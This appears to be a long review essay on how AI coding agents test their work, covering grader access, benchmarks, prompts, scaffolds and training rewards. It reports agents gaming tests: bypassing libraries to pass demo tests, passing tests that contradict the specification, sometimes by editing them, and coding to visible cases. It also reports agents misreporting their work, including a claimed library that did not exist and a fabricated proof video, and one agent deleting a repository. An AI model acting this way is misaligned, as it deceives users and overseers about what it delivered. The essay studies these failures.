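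An agent can't know in advance that further work will change nothing, and sometimes that work repairs a real error. Yang and colleagues tested a rule that stops the agent once its tests have passed twice on the same code. In 386 new sessions, the rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point, though the true loss could be more than 2 points. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping early improved the results because later edits broke more fixes than they repaired. Telling agents in the prompt to stop earlier didn't work well. Fine-tuning on sessions cut off at the second pass reduced costs by 30% and the share of tasks solved by 1.2 points. This suggests that working on after the tests pass is a habit that training can change more easily than instructions can.

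In Lin and colleagues' budget experiment, Claude Code and Codex solved on average only 1.25 percentage points fewer tasks when testing was forbidden than when it was unlimited, and Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens. The true benefit of testing could be somewhat larger. In a stricter version that blocked test commands, Claude Code solved 63 of 100 tasks, compared with 67 when it could test freely, but that difference is too small to distinguish from chance with so few tasks. The models may also have seen some of these well-known bugs in training, which would make testing less necessary. But in 81–100% of the tasks that the two agents failed, their own checks had passed, so running the same checks again would probably have found nothing.

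## What happens when the agent can run the grader's tests?

The grader's tests are a better check than most agents write for themselves, and agents that can run them score much higher. But these agents also tend to stop once the tests pass, and they may neglect any part of the job the tests don't cover.

### One library, with and without the grader

*Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study from June 2026, asked two agents to port a data table from React to Angular, two frameworks for building web pages. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around with the arrow keys. The agents had to deliver a library of reusable parts that other developers can build into their own pages. The React source code served as the specification, so whatever the original table did counted as correct.

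Both agents used GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. The grader's 222 tests clicked and typed in a real browser to check that the new table behaved like the old one. Browser tests can't click on a library, only on a page that uses it, so the tests ran on a demo application. A good solution would therefore be a library plus a demo that calls it.

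The task description was the same in every run, but the agents' working instructions came in three versions:

- **No grader.** The agent had to build and test its components, and stop when it believed they were complete and correct.
- **Grader with a caution.** The agent could run the 222 tests and see their names and results, but not their code. The prompt called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
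- **Grader without the caution.** The prompt told the agent to verify its work with the tests, and to stop when they passed and it had covered what the task required.

Each model worked three times under each version, which makes 18 runs. Every run ended because the agent decided it had finished.

Without access to the grader, the agents wrote real libraries, but these lacked some of the tested behaviours and passed only 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the remaining run, GPT-5.5 opened the test tool's help page once but never ran the tests, and it scored 161.

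Agents also worked longer when they could run the grader's tests. Claude worked for 65 to 221 minutes with access to the tests, running them 35 to 114 times, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without access.

### What the score missed

Suppose a developer asks for a reusable `shipping_fee` function, and the grader checks the fee shown on a demo checkout page. The agent can write the correct rule directly into the page. Every test passes, but a developer who tries to import the function may get the old bug or find that the function doesn't exist.

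To look for this, the researchers audited four features of the table: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each feature, they searched the library for code that implemented it, then checked whether the demo called that code. The last column below shows how many of the four features the demo handled without the library in each run.

| Model | Instructions | Tests passed in each run | Features that bypassed the library |
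|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No grader | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Grader with a caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Grader without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No grader | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Grader with a caution | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Grader without the caution | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

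Of the 11 runs that used the grader, 7 bypassed the library for at least one feature, for a total of 20 features. For 12 of these, the library contained code that the demo never called, and for the other 8 it had no code that could provide the feature. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, though its final message listed reusable table components among what it had built.

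The researchers confirmed the audit with an ablation, in which they replaced a feature's library code with code that did nothing and reran that feature's tests. For all 12 features with unused library code, the results stayed the same. For three features where the audit had found that the demo used the library, the results got worse. In one Claude run, for example, the number of passing resizing tests fell from 29 to 17. A GPT-5.5 run with the same perfect score still passed all 29 after the same change, so its library had contributed nothing to the score.

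The zeros in the runs without a grader are weaker evidence. Those agents weren't asked for a demo, so the researchers wrote the demos and connected them to the libraries, which left the agents no chance to hide a feature in a demo. The audit could still have caught a feature missing from the library, but it was lenient at least once, when it counted one of these Claude libraries as clean even though it had no code for arrow-key navigation. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had asked for a demo in every run.

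Access to the grader also changed what else the agents delivered. Claude's three runs without the grader produced 10, 11 and 11 files of unit tests, while its six runs with the grader produced none. The three libraries built without the grader also included the file needed to publish them as a package, which the other six lacked. Dropping the unit tests made some sense during the work, because the browser tests caught errors that the unit tests had missed. But the grader wasn't part of the delivery, so the next developer to change the library would have no tests to run.

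### Disposition, task or skill?

*Building to the Test* attributes both results to the agents lacking the disposition to try a product the way its users will without being asked. A competent engineer does this, but the agents did not do it in any of the 18 runs. The paper argues that they could have, since an agent that runs a grader 114 times can clearly validate its work.

The best evidence for this view comes from a Claude run without access to the grader. The agent knew it could test the table in an automated browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". The unit tests didn't cover the logic, and the library failed 33 of the browser tests.

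However, running a supplied grader 114 times shows only that an agent can repair errors once a good test has exposed them. In the earlier cost-benefit rule, r was high, but the runs provide little evidence of how often the agent's own browser tests would have detected errors. The agents in the other five runs without a grader never discussed browser tests in the reasoning the researchers could read. They may have lacked the skill to recognise that unit tests were the wrong tool for this job.

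The jump in scores doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. Telling the agents that had no grader to test every interaction in a browser would have been more informative. If their scores had then risen to around 220, they must already have had the skill. The GPT-5.5 run in which the agent ignored the grader does show that an agent can skip a good check that somebody else has written. Using that check would still have taken work, though, because the agent would first have had to build a demo for the tests to run on.

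Lack of skill poorly explains the unused libraries, because the same models built usable libraries when they had no grader. In 12 of the 20 cases, they had also written the relevant library code, and calling it from the demo should have been easier than writing it again.

The grader may instead have led the agents to treat getting 222 tests to pass as the task and the library as optional. Some of their stated plans support this. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library ended up without selection, sorting or resizing. Claude bypassed its library only when the prompt left out the caution about the goal.

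But the task description asked for reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos". GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in both of the cautioned runs that used the grader, so a clear request and a warning weren't enough to prevent this. The final messages are also hard to reconcile with a deliberate switch to a demo, since an agent that had chosen to build a demo had no obvious reason to report a finished library. Perhaps the agent summarised the request as if it had fulfilled it.

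A redefined task explains the unused libraries better than a lack of skill does, while the missing browser tests could come from low propensity or low skill. A redefined task and a missing habit of trying the work as a user would are both problems of propensity, but they suggest different remedies. If the grader redefined the task, adding a test that fails when the demo ignores the library might be enough. If agents lack the habit, each new gap in the tests will cause the same problem.

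Eighteen runs on one task support few firm conclusions. The effect of using the grader on the score is clear, because scores from runs that used it don't overlap with scores from runs that didn't. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in all five runs that used the grader and Claude did so in two of six, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Claude bypassed its library in none of three runs with the caution and two of three without it, which could easily be luck.

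Agents with the grader also received a working copy of the React demo. The grader version without the caution also left out other guidance and added a new rule for when to stop, so the researchers don't attribute the difference in results between the two grader versions to any single line of the prompt.

### When visible tests become a stopping rule

An agent that keeps editing until the tests pass also makes a pass less informative. Suppose the agent from the earlier example does 100 jobs and gets 30 wrong. The visible tests expose 15 of the errors, and the agent properly repairs 9 of those. If it leaves the other 6 failing, the user sees 6 failing programs and 94 passing ones, of which 15 (16%) are wrong. If it instead makes those 6 pass without fixing them, the user sees 100 passing programs, of which 21 (21%) are wrong. Both cases leave 21 wrong programs, but in the second the user no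 longer sees failing tests for 6 of them.

An agent can also stop early while a test is still failing. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set agents 20 projects that take hours, such as writing a compiler. Most of the projects come with visible tests to guide development, and stricter hidden checks decide the result. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a C compiler as final with two known failures among the 780 visible tests. It got no credit because the benchmark requires every test to pass.

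The agent's tests had detected the errors in this case, so the problem wasn't a lack of testing skill. The agent may have been unable to fix the last two, or may have judged 778 to be good enough. Many users would agree, and that judgement would also be reasonable under a score that gives partial credit.

In another run, the same model was extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers can run. It wrote its own test loop, saw 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted with confidence. The official checks had fewer cases, about 31,800, but were stricter. Some contained invalid programs that the interpreter had to reject, and the agent's loop had let such cases through. Similarly, a test of the shop's rule might try thousands of valid amounts but never check that a negative amount produces an error.

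It is uncertain how common such cases are. Desai and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label 526 failed runs from ten of the projects. It labeled stopping early as the main cause in 7.6% of them, poor self-verification in 4.0%, and either code that didn't work or running out of time in 73%. It also flagged some weakness in validation in 524 of the 526, but that is weak evidence about why agents fail, because almost any failed submission contains an error that a better test would have caught.

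*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark that measures the gap between agents' results on visible and hidden tests. Agents build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test does both in one query. The written specification requires these combinations to work, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

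Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, whichever model they used. Their scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models did worse. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to grow with the size of the program, although size explained only about a fifth of its variation. Letting agents work longer against the same visible tests didn't reliably close the gap, and in some setups it widened.

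Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as evidence of gaming the tests, and some of their agents did write code aimed only at the visible cases. But an honest attempt can produce the same gap if its features work separately but fail when combined. All the models had the same visible tests and the same opportunity to stop when they passed. That shared incentive doesn't obviously explain why stronger models do better on the hidden tests, so some of the gap probably reflects skill in designing a large program. However, models can also differ in habits learned in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate skill.

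Agents also seem too confident that their visible results will hold on hidden cases. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 recent models 26 engineering tasks with continuous scores, such as making a database faster or designing an aircraft. Most of the tasks use the same scoring rule for cases the agent can try and for hidden ones. Scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases, and the agents overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points, about what would happen if they expected no drop.

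Part of the drop may come from the hidden cases being harder, since some tasks deliberately test the work under new conditions. The visible scores were still of some use for choosing between attempts. When the researchers selected the attempt with the best visible score out of eight, they got about half of the improvement that selecting by hidden score would have given.

These tasks have no passing score, so agents can't stop just because every test passes. Even so, 91% of runs ended with the agent submitting its final work. Claude models used about the same share of the time limit whether it was long or short, even though they scored higher with more time. An agent that stopped when it had enough evidence would presumably take about as long on the same task whatever the limit. The Claude models' stopping point therefore looks more like a response to the time limit than a judgement that the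 work was ready.

### When the tests contradict the specification

In all these studies, a correct program would pass the visible tests. *ImpossibleBench* changes the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that they conflict with the written specification, to find out which one an agent follows. In the shop example, a €50 order would still have no fee under the specification, but a test would expect a fee of €5. The prompt tells the agent that the specification takes priority. A correct program therefore fails the tests, and an agent that passes them has violated its instructions.

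The benchmark has two versions of this conflict. One changes a single expected result. The other keeps the correct assertion and adds one that contradicts it, so no program can satisfy both without cheating. The agents could see the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure.

On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed the impossible tests 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong, and 54% of the time when two assertions conflicted. On shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong result, it passed 2.9% of the time. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

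The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the short problems. One prompt only asked for code that followed the specification and forbade changes to the tests. With that prompt, GPT-5 and o3 both passed tests with conflicting assertions more than 85% of the time. When a stricter prompt told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Their performance on the normal versions of the problems did not change significantly.

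This is strong evidence of a propensity problem, at least for GPT-5 on small tasks. The strict prompt didn't identify the bad test, so GPT-5 must have been able to find the conflict itself. As in the experiment with bugs that were already fixed, the agent behaved much better once the prompt allowed it to stop without a solution. Training that rewards passing tests could have taught it not to stop without one.

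The same approach worked less well on real projects, where a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A contradiction may be harder to notice among many files, which would point to a lack of skill, or the habit of working until the tests pass may be stronger in that setting, but the experiment doesn't show which.

More capable models generally passed the impossible tests more often, but had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*. These results are compatible because it takes some ingenuity both to satisfy a contradictory test and to build a program whose parts work together. Greater ability can therefore improve the work when the tests agree with the specification, and lead to more violations when they conflict with it.

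Hiding the tests reduced passes on impossible tasks almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the normal tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on the normal tasks and prevented some of the violations. Opus 4.1 improved the most because its violations had mostly involved editing the tests.

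## Does telling agents to test make their code better?

A developer who has no tests to give an agent can still tell it to write its own. Such instructions readily change how much agents test, but have much less effect on how well they test.

### Asking for test files, and forbidding them

Chen and colleagues first measured how often models write test files by default, then reran four of the models on the same 500 issues with changed prompts. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file that runs. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, they deleted the standard prompt's line about testing edge cases and forbade new test files and scripts.

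| Model | New instruction | Issues with a new test file | Issues solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 2.4% → 95.6% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 62.0% → 97.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 97.6% → 30.2% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 88.4% → 14.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

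When told to start or stop writing test files, the models did so on 36.8% to 93.2% of the issues. Gemini had the lowest figure only because it already wrote test files for most issues. None of the changes in the number of solved issues was statistically significant, and Gemini's small drop in token use could also be due to chance.

GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because, with the new prompt, it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Its tests may have improved some repairs and harmed others. But a model's work also varies from one run to the next, so some results would have changed if the old prompt had been run again. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per issue, so we can't tell how many.

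The result does limit how much the new test files can have helped. GPT-5.2 originally failed 28.2% of the issues, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in its success rate runs from −2.8 to +2.8 percentage points. Even at the top of that range, the extra tests would have turned only about one in ten of its failures into successes, after subtracting any correct repairs they spoiled. If the tests had caught half of the errors and the agent had fixed 60% of those, as in the earlier example, its success rate would have risen by about 8 points, ignoring false alarms. But GPT-5.2 may already have been catching the easy errors in ways the study doesn't count, and the prompt asked for only one test file, so a superficial test would have satisfied it.

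The evidence that forbidding test files is harmless is weaker. Kimi's true change could be anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points, which would mean resolving 32 fewer issues out of 500, to a gain of 1.2. DeepSeek's could be anything from a loss of 5.8 to a gain of 2.2. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that the models work equally well without test files. They also don't attribute the differences to the prompt alone, because the old and new runs used different releases of the scaffold for every model except GPT-5.2.

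The issues where the ban worked provide only weak evidence that test files help. DeepSeek solved 21 fewer issues than before among the 373 where it stopped writing test files, and eight more among the 54 where it wrote none either time. But its original runs without a test file were, as noted earlier, unusually poor. A second attempt would tend to do better than those runs, and worse than the original runs with test files, even if test files made no difference.

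### Telling an agent how to test

Telling an agent to "write tests" is a vague instruction. According to *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, engineers who care about testing rate the resulting tests as somewhere between worthless and marginally useful, while people who had hardly tested before are often delighted with them. The essay's author spent a decade at a chip company that relied on randomised tests and admits to a bias towards that method.

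Asking an agent for proof can fail too. The author asked Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug, then asked it to prove its answer. Codex said it had written a test that confirmed the answer, and later produced a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. The video was convincing, but Codex had recorded it in an artificial browser setup designed to show the bug. The author tried the real program by hand and found that the evidence was fabricated.

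Telling agents to use a specific technique that skilled testers use might help. In September 2026, the same programmer tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex. The agent had to implement Zstd, a data-compression format, from its published specification. Most of the 26 prompt conditions named a testing technique, a testing library or a tool for mathematical proof, and four further conditions supplied longer instructions called skills. The programmer ran each condition 80 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort and scored it by the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

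The default prompt, which didn't mention testing, scored well above average. So did the prompt "Make no mistakes", whose runs looked just like the default's. No condition was far ahead of the others.

Agents told to use test-driven development (TDD), in which a programmer writes a failing test and then the code to make it pass, did worse than agents given the default prompt. The TDD agents wrote about twice as many tests, and in 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before they wrote any substantial code, which never happened under the default prompt. But more tests didn't mean better ones. Zstd can split data into four streams, with a small table that gives their positions. The TDD agents wrote more tests of this feature than the default agents but failed the hidden test for it more often. They were more likely to write easy tests, such as one in which all four streams were identical, so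 a program that mixed them up could still pass.

With other techniques, agents often did something that matched the technique's name but not its purpose. When told to compare independent implementations, they wrote the same thing twice, with the same bug in both. When told to use random inputs, they mostly sent random bytes, which a decoder rejects as invalid. They generated random inputs with a realistic structure in only 10 of 160 runs, but about half of those runs found real bugs. Agents with proof tools mostly proved simple facts about arithmetic that was rarely wrong, and some of the proofs only restated their own assumptions.

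A short skill that the programmer had written in a couple of minutes scored highest. It told agents to list likely mistakes before writing any code, then choose a check for each one where the right and wrong readings give different results. For the shop's rule, that means testing €50 instead of €80. Agents were good at listing mistakes but much worse at choosing checks. Zstd stores some of its bits in reverse order, and one agent correctly marked this as risky, worked out the answer separately, audited its code and wrote a test. But the test data was a palindrome, the same forwards and backwards, so the test could not detect that the agent had the order wrong, and it passed.

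Two other approaches did fairly well. Agents scored above average with proptest, a library that generates random inputs and reduces a failing one to a simpler case. Asking for an audit of the finished code gave the best results at high effort but below-average results at medium effort, and it cost considerably more. Of the 152 agents that did the audit, 151 claimed to have found a problem and changed their code, but this is weaker evidence that audits help because results did not clearly improve at both levels of effort.

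This is one experiment, mostly on one task and one model, by a programmer who wrote it up quickly and warns against taking the ranking seriously. With 80 runs, a condition with a true success rate of 50% could easily score from 39% to 61%, so with 30 conditions, some will look good or bad by luck. The agents' behavior in their sessions is more informative than their scores, but it doesn't fully separate skill from effort. An agent that sends random bytes may not know how to build better inputs, or may have stopped once it had technically followed the instruction. Low effort is a less likely explanation for the palindrome, because that agent had already done a lot of extra checking.

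Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, also found that TDD instructions didn't help. They gave a much weaker model, a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and counted how many previously passing tests its changes broke. It broke 6.08% of them with the default prompt and 9.94% with TDD instructions, and solved 31% of the tasks either way. In a third condition, the agent also got a map showing which existing tests belonged to which source files, with a short instruction to run the relevant ones. It broke 1.82% of the tests and solved 29% of the tasks. Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to know which tests to run more than they need a procedure.

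That may be right, but a few tasks largely determine these percentages. In each of the three conditions, 25 or 26 of the submitted changes broke at least one test. Three Django tasks account for 603 of the 799 tests broken under the TDD instructions. With the map, the agent submitted nothing for those three tasks, so it couldn't break any tests there. The default agent also submitted nothing for two of them. If the map does help, it would also be by giving the agent a better check, since the map supplies information that the TDD instructions leave out.

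### Checks that the scaffold enforces

An agent can ignore a prompt to test its code, but a scaffold can block it from finishing until it does. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compares 17 ways of adding verification to seven models, on parts of SWE-bench Verified and of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which agents edited files were followed by a recognised check before the next edit or the end of the session, so there was plenty of room for more checking.

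Besides the reminders discussed earlier, the study tried three designs, in which the scaffold gave an instruction at the start, stepped in when the agent tried to finish, or had a second model review the work. The table shows the change in the share of tasks solved, averaged over the seven models. The ranges cover different versions of each design.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
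|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 points | −1.1 to +3.9 points |
| Request to check before finishing | +0.7 to +4.8 points | −0.5 to +4.1 points |
| Rejection of the finished work | +2.1 to +6.0 points | +4.1 to +6.2 points |
| Review by a separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 points | +3.9 to +6.6 points |

The instruction at the start told agents to run their work the way a user would, inspect the output and fix any defects. Agents produced 90–100% as much text with it as without it, so it didn't make them work longer. In one session, it led MiniMax-M2.5 back to a requirement it had missed, and the model then passed. In another, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for one more test, and with it a script the task needed. The model failed to restore everything, although it had passed the same task without the instruction.

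Rejection is a blunter method, in which the scaffold refuses the agent's finished work and tells it to continue, without having tested the code. The agent learns nothing about where an error might be, yet average results improved on both benchmarks. This suggests that some models had stopped before using all their skill, which is evidence of low propensity. Rejection raised the cost to roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times the normal level. On SWE-bench Verified, every version of rejection did at least as well as the best request to check. An agent can satisfy a request by rerunning an old test, whereas a rejection implies that something is wrong. The outside failure messages in the earlier experiments put the same pressure on the agent.

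The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, working in a fresh conversation. It could run its own checks and report its findings to the agent, but it couldn't edit the work. It gave the largest average gains on Terminal-Bench and cost much less than rejection. Including the agent's revisions, it raised costs by 13–25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified. On 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, raters who didn't know which version was which preferred the reviewed work to the baseline by a net 13 to 24 points. The net preference for work done with only the initial instruction was −3.2 points.

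These gains are surprising because reviewers in BOBA-Bench were barely better than guessing. One difference is that those reviewers had to accept or reject a program, while this critic only had to give the agent something useful to look into. Even a critic that is often wrong can help if the agent tests its claims before acting on them. The study doesn't show how often this happened, or how much of the gain came from the fresh conversation rather than the different model.

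The averages also don't show how much the effect varied between models. On SWE-bench Verified, the critic improved Kimi-K2.7-Code's results by 14 to 21 points but changed Qwen3.7-Max's by between −1 and +5. The reported changes come in steps of a little over one point, which implies only about 75 to 90 runs per model and design, so a difference of several points in one model could be luck. Qwen3.8-Max did better on Terminal-Bench under all 17 designs, but they were all compared with the same baseline. Its improvement could mean that any extra checking helps this model, or that its baseline runs went badly.

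TDD may also help when it is enforced, at least for new programs. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) builds TDD into the workflow for creating web applications instead of leaving it to the prompt. Across 20 applications, an agent using MiniMax M3 scored higher on average with every version of the workflow than without it. Claude Sonnet also improved substantially. Qwen3.5 did not improve consistently when it had to both write the application and interpret the failing tests, so an agent that is forced to test still needs the skill to act on a failure.

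A scaffold can only enforce what it can measure. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a scaffold becomes overconfident when it treats a passing test as the full specification. The critic partly avoids this problem because it can choose a case the agent left out, though it may overlook the same case.

### Instruction files in repositories

Many developers keep standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent receives at the start of every session. These files typically describe the project, its conventions and how to run its tests. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents with and without such files on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one.

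The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. All four also ran more tests when they had a file. But their success rates hardly changed. With files written by a language model, the average success rate was 0.5 points lower than with no file on the well-known projects and 2 points lower on the others. With the developers' own files, it was 2.4 points higher than with no file. None of these differences was statistically significant. The model-written files increased costs by 20–23%.

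Testing instructions were only part of each file, so the study can't isolate their effect. A useful testing rule might have offset a distracting project overview, for example. But the results didn't change when Gloaguen and colleagues removed particular categories of instruction from the model-written files, which is evidence against such offsetting.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar result with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The agents worked with no context file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a set of topic files to consult when needed. Claude solved 53–56% of its tasks across the three conditions, and GPT-5.5 solved 53–59%. Each agent had at most 17 tasks, so this is weak evidence of no effect. Khatri calculates that the experiment would have detected a 30-point difference only 57% of the time.

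A file can also reduce testing. One project's file warned that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per session without the warning, 2.4 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.7 times with the topic files. It ran more targeted tests instead and finished in about a quarter less time. These averages come from only four tasks, and on one of them the number of full runs rose slightly.

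Khatri also examined failures in which the agent's code missed only one to four of the hidden tests. In one, the code was supposed to renew a login token in advance, but it retried after a failure instead. In another, the agent built a complete compiler optimisation with a bug in it. Khatri attributes these failures to a lack of implementation skill, because knowing more about the project would not have prevented them. A well-chosen test might have exposed the compiler bug. But a file written before anyone had thought of the optimisation could only have included a general instruction to test. The agent would still have had to find the case that broke the optimisation.

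## How does the reward used in training shape checking?

The training reward shapes what an agent does even when nobody mentions testing, whereas a prompt affects only one session. Developers can reward only the finished work and hope that checking follows, or they can reward the checks themselves. Both approaches have increased checking in experiments, but a badly chosen reward can also teach an agent to stop checking.

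### How an outcome reward can teach testing

Suppose a developer trains the agent from the earlier example with an outcome reward of 1 or 0. The agent attempts each task 32 times and tests its work in half of those attempts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, subtracts the average reward for a task's 32 attempts from the reward for each attempt. Training then makes every step of an attempt more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

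The example agent passes 79% of the time when it tests and 70% of the time when it doesn't. If half the attempts in a group include tests, the group average is 0.745, and those attempts score 0.045 above it on average. In one group of 32, the difference is only one or two extra passes, which luck can easily reverse. But over thousands of tasks, training will make testing more common, even though the reward doesn't directly count it.

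The same reward can also improve the tests. If the agent sometimes writes tests that catch 90% of its errors, those attempts pass 86% of the time, so training favours them over attempts with weaker tests.

This only works if testing raises the score. The table shows how the average score changes when one part of the example changes.

| Situation | Score with testing | Score without testing | What training favours |
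|---|---|---|---|
| The grader catches every error | 0.79 | 0.70 | Testing |
| The grader misses two-thirds of the errors | 0.93 | 0.90 | Testing, but less strongly |
| The agent's tests catch one error in twenty | 0.709 | 0.70 | Almost neither |
| The same weak tests also lead the agent to spoil correct code | 0.639 | 0.70 | Not testing |
| The agent's tests are good, but the extra length costs 0.1 points | 0.69 | 0.70 | Not testing |

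The third and fourth rows show how a lack of skill can lead to a habit of not testing. An agent that starts out with poor tests gains little or nothing from running them, so training gives it little reason to keep testing and little chance to improve.

An outcome reward also can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. If the agent tests in none of its 32 attempts, there is no attempt with testing to compare with the rest. The attempts give no training signal if they all pass or all fail, because each one then scores exactly the average.

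OpenAI says it trained codex-1 to run tests until they pass, but this doesn't show how the model learned to do so. The habit could have come from a direct reward for running tests or, under the right conditions, from an outcome reward.

### Checking during one training run

In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) provide rare evidence of how checking changes when the reward depends only on the final result. They removed working features from open-source projects and asked MiMo-V2.5, a Xiaomi model, to rebuild them. Hidden tests, based on how the original code behaved, scored each attempt 1 or 0. The model trained on 5,545 such tasks, with 32 attempts at each.

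After its last edit, the agent ran an average of 2.03 different verification commands early in training and 2.53 late in training. These included project tests, temporary test programs and one-line checks. On 200 tasks held back from training, the pass rate rose from 35.0% to 44.7%.

Testing was also correlated with success, which is necessary for an outcome reward to strengthen it. Ye and colleagues compared attempts at the same task at the same stage of training and found that attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). Task difficulty can't explain much of this gap, but differences in how well the agent understood the task could, so the checks may not have caused all of it.

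Even if they did, checking would explain less than half of the improvement. The pass rate rose by 9.7 points, but it would have risen by only 4.2 if every attempt had gone from having no self-written check to having one. The agent also changed in other ways, such as reading and searching more before its first edit (40 times late in training, compared with 27 early on).

The change in checking carried over unevenly to other benchmarks. The number of different checks rose from 2.01 to 2.61 on Terminal-Bench, from 0.80 to 0.96 on SWE-bench Pro, and from 0.93 to 0.99 on ProgramBench, where agents build whole programs. On SWE-bench Pro, sessions also became a third longer, so checks made up a slightly smaller part of the work.

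These counts show that an agent can come to check more during training while its reward depends only on the result. They come from early and late stages of training with a single reward, so they can't show what a different reward would have done. They also can't distinguish a test of the shop's rule at €80 from a test at €50.

The quality of the grader probably matters too. Ye and colleagues had other agents attempt each task and rejected tasks whose hidden tests accepted wrong solutions or failed correct ones. Training on 3,000 of the remaining tasks gave better results on three benchmarks than training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones. But the filtering also removed broken setups, leaked solutions and tasks that were too easy or too hard, so better tests may explain only part of the gain.

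### Rewarding valid tests

A developer can reward testing directly rather than wait for it to improve results. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on programming-competition problems to alternate between writing code and writing tests for it. After each round of tests, the model sees which ones its code failed and can revise both the code and the tests. The loop ends when the code passes or the model reaches a turn limit, which was three during training.

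The outcome reward has two parts. The model gets 1 point for using the required format and loses 1 point otherwise. It also gets up to 5 points, depending on the share of hidden tests its final code passes.

The turn-level reward also scores each step. For a revision, the reward is 5 times the increase in the share of hidden tests passed, so going from 60% to 80% scores 1 point. For a round of tests, the reward is the share of those tests that pass on a reference solution known to be correct. The model's own code doesn't affect this score, so the model can't raise it by writing easy code that passes its own tests.

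A test is valid if it passes on the reference solution, which means it expects the right answer. Valid tests avoid false alarms, but they can still miss bugs. Suppose an agent writes ten tests of the shop's shipping rule, all for amounts far from €50. All ten pass on the correct program, so they score 1.0, but they also pass on the buggy one. Another agent writes ten harder tests and gets the expected fee wrong in two of them. This set scores only 0.8, although it is more useful because one of the eight valid tests checks €50 and exposes the bug.

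Jin and colleagues partly close this gap by also giving each round of tests credit for the revision that follows it. If the test at €50 leads to a repair that raises the share of hidden tests passed from 80% to 100%, the harder set earns another point, for a total of 1.8. The outcome reward is also higher. The easy tests lead to no repair, so their total stays at 1.0.

For a rare bug, the easy tests can still earn more reward than the harder ones. If only one hidden test in a hundred covers €50, repairing the bug adds 0.05 points to the credit for the tests and 0.05 to the outcome reward. That total gain of 0.1 points is less than the 0.2 the harder tests lose for the two invalid ones. Ordinary silent misses may often be bugs of this kind, since the checks the agent already runs did not catch them.

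The experiments suggest that the loop mattered more than the reward for valid tests. The table compares models based on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by how many problems they solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 26.6% |
| Outcome reward, code written in a single turn | 33.9% |
| Outcome reward, alternating code and tests | 37.5% |
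| Turn-level reward, alternating code and tests | 38.0% |

Alternating between code and tests added 3.6 points, though the model could also run code and take up to six turns. Rewarding individual turns added another 0.5 points, which could easily be ordinary variation between training runs.

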